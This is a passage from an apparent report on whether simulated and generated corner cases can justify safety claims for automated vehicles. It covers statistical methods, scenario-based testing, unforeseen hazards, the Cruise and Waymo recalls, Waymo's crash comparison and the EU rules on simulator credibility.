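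The two teams also disagree about error ranges. Badithela and colleagues object that the control-variate method estimates its own variance from a small sample, so a nominal 90% interval may contain the true value less than 90% of the time. In their simulated check, adding simulations could make the interval less reliable. SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of tests, provided the results lie within known limits and the tester draws all the situations at random from the intended mix. This guarantee is worth having for a safety claim, even if it makes the interval wider.

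Because the real tests are drawn at random, the estimate still depends on exposure, meaning how often each situation occurs in normal driving. If a developer picks interesting drives for the real tests, as test teams often do, those tests are no longer a sample of normal driving. Luo and colleagues list this as a limit of their method, and also note that it can estimate only averages.

### When the real tests contain no failures

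For corner cases, r is usually unknown. Suppose a car fails in one encounter in 1,000 and the developer has 138 paired tests. There is an 87% chance that none of the real tests contains a failure. In that case, all the real results are the same, so their variance is zero and the formula for r divides zero by zero. The developer can't tell from these tests whether the simulator would predict every failure or none.

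Even knowing r, the correlation between simulated and real failures, wouldn't help much. Suppose the car fails equally rarely in simulation and on the road, and half of the real failures also occur in simulation. Then r is about 0.5, which reduces the variance of the estimate by at most 25%. To estimate a failure rate of one in a million to within 10%, the developer would need 75 million real encounters instead of 100 million. With r = 0.8, the developer would still need 36 million.

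A developer could measure something more common than failures, such as the closest distance to another vehicle. Every test then gives a useful result, but an average distance doesn't show how often the distance falls to zero.

A developer could also stage dangerous cases on a track instead of waiting for them. Luo and colleagues suggest treating such targeted tests as a form of importance sampling. The real tests would then include some failures, and the developer could estimate r for the staged scenes. But the developer would again have to weight the results by p, and scenes too hard to stage would still have no real results.

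### The dispute over scenario-based testing

In *scenario-based testing*, a team runs a chosen list of situations instead of counting miles of ordinary driving. Most synthetic corner cases enter a safety case this way. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that the practice can't yet show when to stop testing, how much risk remains afterwards, whether it improves safety more than driving miles does, or how the simulator's fidelity affects the result. A team may run every situation on its list and still not know the probability of a crash.

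They propose weighting the failure rate in each class of scenario by exposure and adding up the results, much like the first term of the risk bound. Without the weights, a team may spend its time on faults that hardly matter. They cite a study of IBM software in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

They also show that neither scenario-based testing nor ordinary driving always finds dangerous faults faster. Suppose a team has 10,000 tests. For scenario-based testing, it divides the possible situations into 100 classes and runs 100 tests in each. If a fault lies in a class that makes up one in 10,000 real encounters, ordinary driving would test that class only about once, so scenario-based testing is far more likely to find the fault. If the class makes up 20% of encounters, ordinary driving would test it about 2,000 times and is more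 likely to find the fault. This comparison assumes that each test within the class is equally likely to reveal the fault under either method. A good search tool would make each scenario-based test more likely to reveal it.

Zhao and colleagues propose testing a simulator's fidelity by checking whether it gives a failure rate similar to the one on the road. In their invented example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but the data give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulations raises this to 91%. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and meets the 95% requirement. The team then runs 50,000 simulations and estimates a near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%.

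That last range is precise only for the simulator. The check allowed a difference of 2 percentage points, so the rate on the road could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. That tolerance would be useless for crashes, and a much smaller one would require far more real data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that when failures are rare, a small real sample will usually contain none. A simulator in which the car never crashes would match such a sample perfectly. They conclude that failing the check is good evidence of a problem, but that proving a simulator faithful also requires evidence about its physical models and how it was developed. They leave the method for combining this evidence to future work.

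No direct rebuttal appears to have been published, but other researchers have proposed ways to fill the gap. *TeraSim* (2025), released shortly before the critique, also states that predefined scenarios can't provide a crash rate. It proposes simulating natural traffic and applying importance sampling instead. The difficulty then lies in estimating p.

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) keeps the list of scenarios but weights each result by risk and adds tests until the error range is small enough. The number of extra tests for each case is proportional to the square root of its risk weight, so a case with four times the weight gets twice as many. This gives a stopping rule and an estimate of performance, but someone still has to supply the weights and show that the simulated results hold on the road.

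*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) addresses the critique most directly. According to the paper, methods such as importance sampling typically need detailed data, fully specified prior beliefs or validated simulation models. It instead examines which cautious claims a developer can still justify when the records of real driving are too coarse to provide these inputs.

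## Can generated cases contain hazards that nobody imagined?

A generator can produce hazards that nobody specifically imagined, but only from elements that somebody built into it or that its training data contain. All other hazards fall under p(U) in the bound on risk, which is the share of encounters that are rare and that the generator omits. A developer has to estimate p(U) from real driving. A statistical method for estimating how often something entirely new will turn up can help only if the log of real events is a fair sample.

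### The imagination objection

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) objects that simulation only "tests things you have thought of". Koopman makes the same objection to closed test tracks.

Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives an example of the problem. He once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. Something looked odd, so he slowed down. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he couldn't see. If he had driven between the dog and its owner, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog, and perhaps the owner too.

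Suppose an engineer rebuilds this scene in a simulator that has people and dogs but no leashes. The car drives through the gap without touching anyone and passes the test. Adding a leash might not help. If the test counts only collisions with people, animals and vehicles, a car that snags the leash still passes unless the simulator also models what the leash does to the dog.

The objection is therefore that a generator can produce only what its parameters, object library, training data and prompts allow, and that a test can detect only the failures its pass criterion covers.

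Fixing bugs doesn't remove either limit. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe what software testers call the pesticide paradox. If a team reruns the same simulation and repairs the software until it passes, the software will be free of the bugs those tests can find, but it may still fail in situations only slightly different from the tests.

But the objection is too strong if taken literally. An engineer who gives a simulator ranges for a pedestrian's timing hasn't thought of every combination, and some combinations may cause failures the engineer didn't expect. How far a generator can go beyond what its designers imagined depends on what is new about the hazard.

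### New combinations, omitted elements and true unknowns

Some hazards are unforeseen combinations of familiar elements. Koopman's example uses a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any adequate training set contains. If a person is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign from "stop" to "slow". A car that treats the worker's sign as an ordinary stop sign will drive into the roadworks too early.

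Search algorithms are good at finding such combinations. A generator with 30 independent yes/no features can produce more than a billion of them, too many for any team to think through. But the engineers must include a feature for whether the pole is fixed, and the pass criterion must include the rule about waiting for the worker. Otherwise the search may produce the right scene but record a pass.

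Other hazards involve things that the designers left out but that appear in the generator's training data. For example, a simulator's object library may have no car-sized tumbleweed, while a model trained on a huge video collection may be able to draw one. Waymo bases its claim that its world model can go beyond what its fleet has seen on this kind of training. Its published examples include the tumbleweed, a lion and a car with furniture balanced on its roof.

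That claim is plausible, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Waymo describes these scenes as products of its text controls, so somebody apparently had to think of a lion before the model generated one. The model then filled in details the prompt left open, such as how the lion moves, and those details could create an unexpected hazard. Using a language model to write the prompts could reduce how much people have to imagine themselves. Koopman expects training data made with generative AI to help with some combinations, but he doubts that it will be enough, because of generative AI's statistical nature.

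The remaining hazards are absent from both the design and the training data. Examples are hard to give, because anyone who can name a hazard has already imagined it. The best candidates are hazards that automated cars themselves create. Koopman warns that a power cut could confuse many robotaxis at once, and that their requests for help could overwhelm the human remote assistants. No video could have shown this before robotaxi fleets existed. A generator that tests one car at a time can't produce it either, however realistic its streets are, because the danger comes from many cars needing help at the same time.

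Finding hazards that nobody on the team has imagined takes real operation, incident reports or people from outside the team. Outsiders can help because these hazards may be routine for them. Koopman mentions stop signs that tell drivers to give way to crossing jet fighters. He has seen such crossings at naval air stations, and anyone who works there could have told the developers about them.

### An experiment with a language model as generator

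Few experiments appear to measure how novel generated scenarios are. The closest recent experiment used a simulated robot rather than a car. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) had a language model design rooms in which the robot had to visit up to 20 numbered tiles in order while avoiding up to 10 obstacles. A second language model criticised each layout so that the first could revise it. After each simulation, the program prompted for either a variation on a layout that had caused trouble or something new.

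The researchers compared 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random ones and ran each layout 50 times. The language model's layouts caused more failed runs and more collisions. They also revealed that the robot can hit things when a blocked tile forces it to reverse, because it has no rear-facing laser sensor. The language model could use only obstacles and tiles, which shows that familiar elements can reveal a weakness in the right arrangement.

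But the language model covered less of the space of possible rooms than random placement did. It usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and it tended to produce tidy patterns such as circles, arcs and diamonds. Its assessments of difficulty were also unreliable. It described one layout as having obstacles "in strategic positions to block the most direct routes", but the robot completed all 50 runs there without a collision.

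The layout format set a firmer limit, because the language model could only return positions, sizes and numbers for tiles and stationary obstacles. The model may well have learned from its training text that people walk through rooms and floors get wet, but it couldn't include either in a layout. Hodge and colleagues note that adding moving obstacles would require changing the format. A team that wants a language model to find what a simulator omits could therefore ask it to describe hazards in ordinary language, then check which ones the simulator can't represent.

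Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no absolute measure of coverage. They suggest switching between language models to get more variety. This should help to the extent that the models differ, but models trained on much the same text may leave out the same things.

### What full coverage leaves out

Coverage measures for scenario sets show how much of a list of situations a set of tests includes. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, define a list of features, such as a junction, rain or a crossing pedestrian, and treat each possible combination as a class of scenario. Their measure is

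coverage = classes observed / classes possible.

Three independent yes/no features give 2³ = 8 classes, so a set of drives that contains only one class covers 12.5% of them.

The researchers applied the measure to random traffic in the CARLA simulator. By treating each simulated vehicle in turn as the car under test, they got 1,104 hours of driving, which they cut into 113,767 segments. These segments covered every class defined by road layout and traffic signs alone. When the classes also included traffic, weather and time of day, the segments covered only 26% of them, and 3,702 classes never appeared.

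Some classes were missing or rare. For example, no segment combined a stop sign with heavy traffic, and only 0.25% of the segments on multi-lane roads included overtaking. An engineer could use such gaps to decide which scenes to simulate next.

However, the measure can't reveal a feature missing from the list, so even full coverage doesn't show that the list is complete. Schallau and colleagues left out temporary changes to the road, such as roadworks, because their simulator had none. If they had added roadworks as one more yes/no feature that can occur in every class, the number of possible classes would have doubled, and the same drives would have covered 50% of the road layout classes instead of 100%.

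A list can also be too coarse. Schallau and colleagues count a pedestrian as crossing if the person is in the car's lane and at most 10 metres ahead. A pedestrian who was visible all along and one who has just stepped out from behind a van both fit this definition, so either one would cover the class. One safe run would also be weak evidence about the car's failure rate in that class.

Developers face the same problem when they use synthetic images to fill gaps in a dataset. In *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025) compare a dataset with a list of operating conditions and generate images for the poorly represented ones. Their example list gives the weather as sunny, cloudy or rainy, so a dataset could cover all three and still contain no fog. They limit their analysis to listed conditions and write that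 conditions outside the list may require supervision and a fallback.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

Although nobody can list the kinds of event missing from a log, it is possible to estimate how often they will occur. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good, who worked on the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Geneticists use the same idea to decide how many more genomes to sequence.

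The *Good-Turing estimate* needs only the number of events in the log, n, and the number of kinds that appear exactly once, f₁. As *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) sets out, the estimate is

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n.

If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 40 of them are each the only event of their kind, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%. At that rate, about one of the next 250 events would be of a new kind.

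We can see why this works by removing one event from the log at random. Its kind is missing from the other 9,999 events only if it was one of the 40, which has a 0.4% chance. The next event on the road has almost the same chance of being a kind missing from the log, because it is also a random draw compared with about 10,000 others.

A developer can use this to estimate p(U). Suppose the log includes kinds of events that the generator can't produce, and these account for 60 of the 10,000 events, or 0.6%. Adding 0.4% for kinds that haven't appeared yet gives 1%. This is cautious because the generator may be able to produce some of the unseen kinds. If one encounter in 1,000 is unusual enough to enter the log, p(U) is about one in 100,000.

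The same calculation, applied to generated cases, estimates the chance that the generator's next scene will be of a new kind. If a generator has produced 10,000 scenes and every kind has appeared many times, the estimate is zero. The next scene will almost certainly be of a familiar kind, so running the generator longer is pointless. The estimate does not apply to the next event on the road, because the scenes are a sample of what the generator produces. A simulator with 50 objects in its library, none of them an elephant, would soon reach an estimate of zero even if elephants were common on real roads.

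The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of event. If engineers file every deer, dog and elephant under "animal in the road", few kinds will appear only once and the estimate will be low. If they record the species, the weather and the time of day, most events may be unique. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this with data from wearable motion sensors. The researchers sorted 1,533 five-second recordings into 14 activities. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44 kinds, and adding the intensity of the movement gave 78. The estimated share of poorly represented situations rose each time. With a much finer division, about 95% of the sensor's use fell into kinds with fewer than five recordings. That figure includes kinds recorded up to four times, so it is not the chance of something completely new.

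For safety evidence, it is sensible to treat two events as the same kind if the car's handling of one gives good reason to expect that it will handle the other. The estimate then depends on engineering judgement, but that judgement is about how the car will perform, which is the relevant question.

The log must also be a random sample of the driving that the estimate is meant to cover. A log from Phoenix can't show how many new kinds of event a fleet will meet in its first snowy winter. The log also omits events that nobody notices. A car that narrowly misses a taut leash may record an uneventful trip.

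### The heavy tail

Koopman's 2018 slides use a simple calculation to show why rare surprises might make testing futile. In the example, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. There are 100 kinds of surprise in one case and 100,000 in the other. In both cases, the developer drives a billion miles and fixes everything that goes wrong.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
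| Miles per occurrence of each kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds that appear | all 100 | about 1,000 (1%) |
| Kinds that appear exactly once | almost certainly none | about 990 |
| Good-Turing chance that the next surprise is of a new kind | about 0% | about 99% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | no surprises left | 1.01 million |

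If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 billion miles on average, a billion miles of testing and a thousand fixes would improve the car by 1%. Statisticians call such a distribution *heavy-tailed* because its many rare events add up to a large share of the total. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles would be far too few to reveal most of these surprises.

The rows on kinds that appear once and on the Good-Turing estimate are not in the slides, but they suggest how a developer could tell which world it is in. Both logs contain 1,000 surprises, so the developer can't tell them apart by the rate alone but can by counting the kinds that appear only once.

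The calculation assumes a heavy tail and doesn't show that real roads have one. In the slides, the words "Heavy Tail Distribution" are followed by a question mark. Koopman is more confident in his 2026 essay, but he gives examples instead of a measurement. The calculation also assumes that each kind of surprise needs its own fix. But a car that slows down for any large unfamiliar object could handle an elephant, a lion and a tumbleweed without training on any of them, so failures may not have a heavy tail even if unusual situations do. Waymo's low rate of serious-injury crashes suggests that its cars cope with at least some surprises in this way, although the company's figures don't show how many.

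The leash example is a reason not to rely too much on one general rule. A leash is small, and a camera may not detect it at all. If many dangerous surprises are like that, the rule won't cover them.

### Shrinking the "unknown unsafe" region

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, for example because its sensors can't detect a thin cable. It sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The "unknown unsafe" region contains the hazardous scenarios the developer doesn't know about. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the developer has to show that the remaining risk from these scenarios is acceptable.

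Researchers often say that their generators explore the region of unknown hazards, where "unknown" can mean either a new arrangement of known obstacles or a new kind of hazard. Hodge and colleagues count a layout as unknown and unsafe if it makes the robot break a safety rule. The language model discovered unknown hazards in the first sense, since nobody had known that those particular arrangements would trap the robot, but the obstacles themselves were already known. A generator that finds a thousand such layouts reduces the unknown region but leaves the part with moving people or wet floors unexplored.

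*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) made a similar distinction. It stated that, to the researchers' knowledge, existing methods did not help identify new *triggering conditions*, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in the system, such as low sun that blinds a camera.

Structured hazard analysis can find more hazards because it starts from the harm. In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, engineers take each action the car can perform, such as braking, and ask when it would be dangerous to perform it, leave it out or time it badly. For the dog, they might ask when it is dangerous to drive through a gap that looks empty. That question leads to leashes, chains, tow ropes and glass, even if no one on the team has ever seen a dog on a cable. The engineers still have to think of the answers, but a list of objects would not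 have prompted the question. Hodge and colleagues point out that such an analysis can yield many scenarios, of which only a small portion are edge cases, so generated tests could complement it.

Field monitoring finds some of what the analysis misses. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, outline how monitoring could support a safety argument if the developer watches for unusual situations and near misses and responds before a similar situation causes a serious loss. The paper adds that the argument has to deal with edge cases that occur together. Monitoring works well if near misses are much more common than crashes, but a power cut that stops a whole fleet may happen without an earlier near miss.

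Monitoring also makes generators more useful. Once a real event has revealed the leash, engineers can add it to the simulator and vary its length, its height and the lighting. Waymo's tool for turning ordinary dashcam videos into simulations could speed this up, because a stranger's video may show a hazard that nobody at the company would have typed into a prompt. In the world with 100,000 kinds of surprise, however, adding them one at a time would barely help, so each discovery would need to lead to a fix that covers many related hazards.

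Both methods leave some hazards undiscovered. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) criticises industry standards for using terms that focus on specifically identified hazards. ISO 21448 partly addresses this by including unknown scenarios, but a developer can't design a specific protection against a hazard that nobody has found.

The car therefore needs a general way to respond to hazards that nobody imagined. Koopman's post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that automated vehicles must be able to detect when they encounter something unexpected. They could then slow down, stop or ask a remote assistant. This would leave p(U) in the risk bound unchanged, but it would justify assuming that the car fails in only some of the omitted situations instead of all. Koopman's 2026 essay calls this detection a huge technical challenge, because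 machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A remote assistant also needs to understand the scene, have enough time and control to act, and make the right decision.

Synthetic cases can help to test this ability even if they don't include the hazards the car will eventually meet. A developer can show the car many things that it has never trained on and count how often it becomes cautious. But a car that slows down for every simulated elephant may still drive straight at a cable, so the result is only as general as the range of things tested.

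## What do recalls and crashes show about simulated preparation?

Robotaxis have failed on public roads in situations that probably nobody had specified in a test, and with familiar hazards such as floods, roadworks and stopped school buses. The main evidence is the recall reports that the companies filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. The companies rarely mention simulation in these reports, so readers can narrow down which premise of the safety argument failed but can seldom identify it.

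Recalled robotaxis usually don't go to a garage. Waymo owns its whole fleet, and its *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes the recall as a way to inform the public of a software update the company had already begun.

### A pedestrian under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, set off from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane but stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her without braking and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

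Cruise (2024) published a redacted analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which traced the second movement to a misjudged impact. The software inferred which side of the car had hit her from her last tracked position. She was so close to the car that its lidar could detect only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side impact and made the car pull over, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. An error in the map kept the software from registering that the car was already in the outermost lane. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

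To reproduce this failure, a simulator would have to keep running after the collision, place a person under the car and calculate what the lidar would detect at very close range. Adaptive stress testing searches for sequences that end in a crash, but this defect appeared only after the crash. A simulator that gave the software the pedestrian's exact position would also have hidden the defect.

After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running "extensive simulation tests" of similar situations, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, a tenfold range even with a real crash to work from. It recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The report doesn't state whether the old software repeated its mistake in the simulations. If it did,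 the earlier tests had probably omitted the situation; otherwise, the simulator failed to reproduce what happened on the road.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reports that Cruise staff used the words "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether a car could track a pedestrian through such an impact. People who think this way are unlikely to write the scene as a test. But much of the danger was ordinary. Koopman points out that if the pedestrian had noticed the Nissan, she might have run back into the Cruise car's path. The car had also more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be out of the way in time. It would have passed a test of that part of the drive that counted only collisions, although Koopman argues that it may have broken California's traffic rules.

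Koopman and Exponent also disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when she landed in its lane, but it did so only 0.25 seconds before. Koopman concludes that an immediate reaction would have prevented the collision, while Exponent concludes that it may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. A developer who simulates the scene has to decide whether to compare the car with a human driver or with the fastest possible response, because the same run could pass by one standard and fail by the other.

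### Two cars and one towed truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a shared turn lane, pulling a pickup truck backwards. The pickup's rear wheels were turned, so it stuck out at an angle into the next lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a Waymo car approaching from behind hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo found that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, and recalled 444 vehicles.

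This looks like an unforeseen combination of familiar elements. A simulator could include tow trucks and pickups but never produce this scene if its towed vehicles always follow directly behind. Waymo hasn't said publicly whether its simulator had this limitation. If it did, this case contradicts the premise that the situations the generator leaves out are rare or harmless.

Waymo describes the configuration as "exceptionally rare", which may be true per mile driven, but the second collision shows why a per-mile average can mislead. Once the pickup was on the road, every Waymo car that came up behind it faced the same problem with the same software. The two collisions were therefore not independent, although the rule of three assumes independent events.

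This also affects the Good-Turing estimate, which depends on how many kinds of event appear exactly once in a log. If Waymo logged the two collisions separately, this kind would appear twice and no longer count towards the estimate, although both involved the same badly towed truck. A developer should count them as one event when making this estimate.

### Floods, roadworks and school buses

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Transport Topics (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept driving. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might do the same on other fast roads.

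Waymo had clearly anticipated floods, since its software could detect potentially impassable water and its February 2026 demonstration of a world model included a flooded cul-de-sac. Waymo hasn't said that this scene was part of its release tests, and a cul-de-sac is a poor substitute for a 40 mph road. Still, the case shows that a developer can anticipate and even simulate a hazard without having a car that handles it.

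Several explanations fit the recall report. Waymo may have tested floods only on slower roads. It may have tested them on fast roads, where the car stopped in simulation but not in reality. Or the car may have driven on in simulation too, and Waymo may have counted slowing down as good enough. Floods are hard to score because a car should drive through a puddle but not through deep water, and the two may look much the same. If a simulator draws water on the road without changing how the car moves, even a car that drives into a deep flood will come out safely.

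As an interim fix, Waymo kept its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This makes a car less likely to encounter a flood but doesn't change how it responds if it does. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still developing the final remedy.

The roadworks recall covered 3,871 vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including improvements to how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction.

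The report attributes the May events to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the software's priorities were the problem, testing each hazard separately could have missed it. A car might avoid a construction zone when there is no other hazard, and avoid a hazard in its lane when the neighbouring lane is open, but choose wrongly when it faces both at once.

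The 13 entries the report counts were also clustered on three days, because several cars with the same software met similar closures. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the fix. The new software is better at recognising construction zones, gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one.

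An earlier recall concerned Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the affected software ran from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. This suggests that an update introduced or worsened the problem. If so, comparing the old and new software in the same simulated scenes might have revealed it.

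The report adds that no collisions occurred while the cars were passing the buses, so a test that counted only collisions would have passed all of these drives. The flood and roadworks reports don't mention any collisions either. For such hazards, the premise that each case has a correct label also requires the right rule for what the car should do.

### What the recall record leaves out

Recalls show the failures that got through a developer's tests, but not the ones the tests prevented. Suppose engineers use simulation to find and fix 990 of 1,000 dangerous defects before release, and the other 10 lead to recalls. The public would also see 10 recalls if there had been only 10 defects and simulation had found none. The recalls therefore can't show whether simulation finds 99% of defects or 0%.

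The reports also contain little about causes. All five leave the field for the cause blank or mark it "not reported", as in Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), although some explain the cause elsewhere. They are also the companies' own accounts. In briefings the day after its crash, Cruise did not explicitly tell regulators about the dragging. According to a summary Cruise later published, staff relied on a video to show it, but connection problems impeded or prevented regulators from seeing that part.

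Developers rarely publish their simulated test sets, so outsiders usually can't check whether the tests included a particular hazard. A recall would be much more informative if the developer reported whether a similar scene had been in the original tests, how the car had performed, and whether the old software failed again when engineers rebuilt the scene in simulation.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

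Waymo's crash record is the main evidence to set against these failures. In its comparison with human drivers, Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Of the 271 million miles, Phoenix accounts for 92 million, the San Francisco Bay Area 82 million, Los Angeles 67 million, Austin 21 million and Atlanta 9 million. The last two columns below are approximate because they are calculated from the published reductions.

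| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 82% | 357 | 435 | 80 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,030 | 185 |

The estimated 95% reduction is based on about three Waymo crashes. If we treat those crashes as independent and the human figure as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a large improvement.

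The comparison is Waymo's own analysis, but according to Quartz (2026), the research has been peer reviewed and includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* suggests that Waymo's advantage may be even larger, because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes. That follows only if Waymo's figures for human drivers don't already account for unreported crashes.

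The good crash record and the recalls are compatible, partly because they cover different things. San Antonio, where the flood incident happened, isn't among the five areas in the comparison. The human benchmarks in an earlier edition of the Waymo safety page are for surface streets, so the comparison may not cover freeway construction zones either. Driving past a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the injury count, even if it's dangerous.

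Waymo has now driven enough miles to reveal some very rare defects. A defect that caused collisions at the rate Cruise estimated for its own defect would have caused about 3 to 27 collisions in 271 million miles.

The comparison also can't show how much simulation contributed. Waymo reports driving tens of billions of miles in simulation, but its cars also benefit from several kinds of sensor, detailed maps, road experience and limits on where they operate. Waymo has no comparable fleet developed without simulation. According to Carscoops, one of the video clips Waymo released shows a pedestrian running out from behind a parked car and a robotaxi stopping in time. Apart from the fog, this is close to the corner case that a developer would want to simulate, but the clip doesn't show whether the car stopped in time because of simulated practice.

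## What do standards and regulators require before simulated results count?

In the European Union, a manufacturer may use simulation to help get an automated vehicle approved, but must first show that the simulator is credible for that purpose. The manufacturer chooses the required accuracy and must justify the choice. New United Nations rules take a similar approach. In the United States, no federal rule appears to require such a check. Some of these rules cover rare cases, but none appears to require an estimate of the danger from situations a simulator omits.

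### What the European Union lets simulation prove

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the conditions for *type approval* of automated driving systems. A vehicle design must pass this official check before the manufacturer can sell it. The regulation covers vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated parking but left the rules on simulation unchanged.

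An approved vehicle must not put its occupants and other road users at greater risk than a human-driven vehicle in a similar service would. The suggested target, given in a footnote, is one death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may use another measure. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that rate. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, almost three times what Waymo has driven without a human driver.

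The regulation relies on chosen scenarios as well as driving. Manufacturers may use simulation, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or in traffic, but not to replace the physical tests that the regulation lists. The approval authority must also check selected functions on a track and the vehicle's overall behaviour on real roads.

When a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction, the rule requires the car to reduce its speed by at least 20 km/h before impact. A car travelling at 50 km/h that hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h meets this requirement, so a simulated test could count as a pass despite the collision. If the pedestrian is in plain view and crosses at no more than 5 km/h, the car must avoid the collision altogether at speeds up to 60 km/h.

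### The credibility assessment, step by step

The assessment is meant to establish the "envelope" within which a simulator can support an approval. The manufacturer documents its evidence in a "simulation handbook" and keeps the handbook up to date for as long as it uses the simulator.

#### Intended use

The manufacturer first describes the simulator, the objective of the tests and how the results will support its safety claims. It lists the simulator's assumptions, known limitations and sources of uncertainty. It also has to justify the difference it allows between simulated and real results, given the tests' objective.

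Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, explain why a simulator can't be valid for every purpose. A simple model of a car's motion may be good enough for one test but too simple for another, so the assessor needs to know which models the team used and with which settings.

The depth of the assessment depends on how badly people could be hurt if the simulator is wrong and how much its results influence the driving system. Some models need the full assessment, some need it only if the assessor decides they do, and some don't need it at all.

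#### Management and competence

The manufacturer has to keep every version of the simulator that produced data for the approval, record what changed between versions, and trace each result to the version and settings that produced it. This matters because an update to the simulator can change a verdict even if the driving software stays the same.

The manufacturer must also show that the people who validate the simulator and those who use it to test the car are competent. It documents their training and its procedures for maintaining their skills. The authority reviews this evidence but may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of the team's competence with its own.

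#### Checking the program

Before comparing the simulator with reality, the manufacturer checks that the program correctly implements its equations. The manufacturer looks for coding faults, estimates rounding and other numerical errors, and searches for combinations of inputs that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic. It also runs a *sensitivity analysis*, changing the inputs slightly to see which affect the result most.

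These checks suit a conventional physics simulator better than a world model. Engineers can compare an equation for braking distance with an exact solution, but no exact solution exists for how a generated elephant should move. The regulation doesn't exclude world models, however. It also requires random simulations to be repeatable, and a manufacturer could meet that condition by fixing the model's random numbers.

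#### Validation against physical tests

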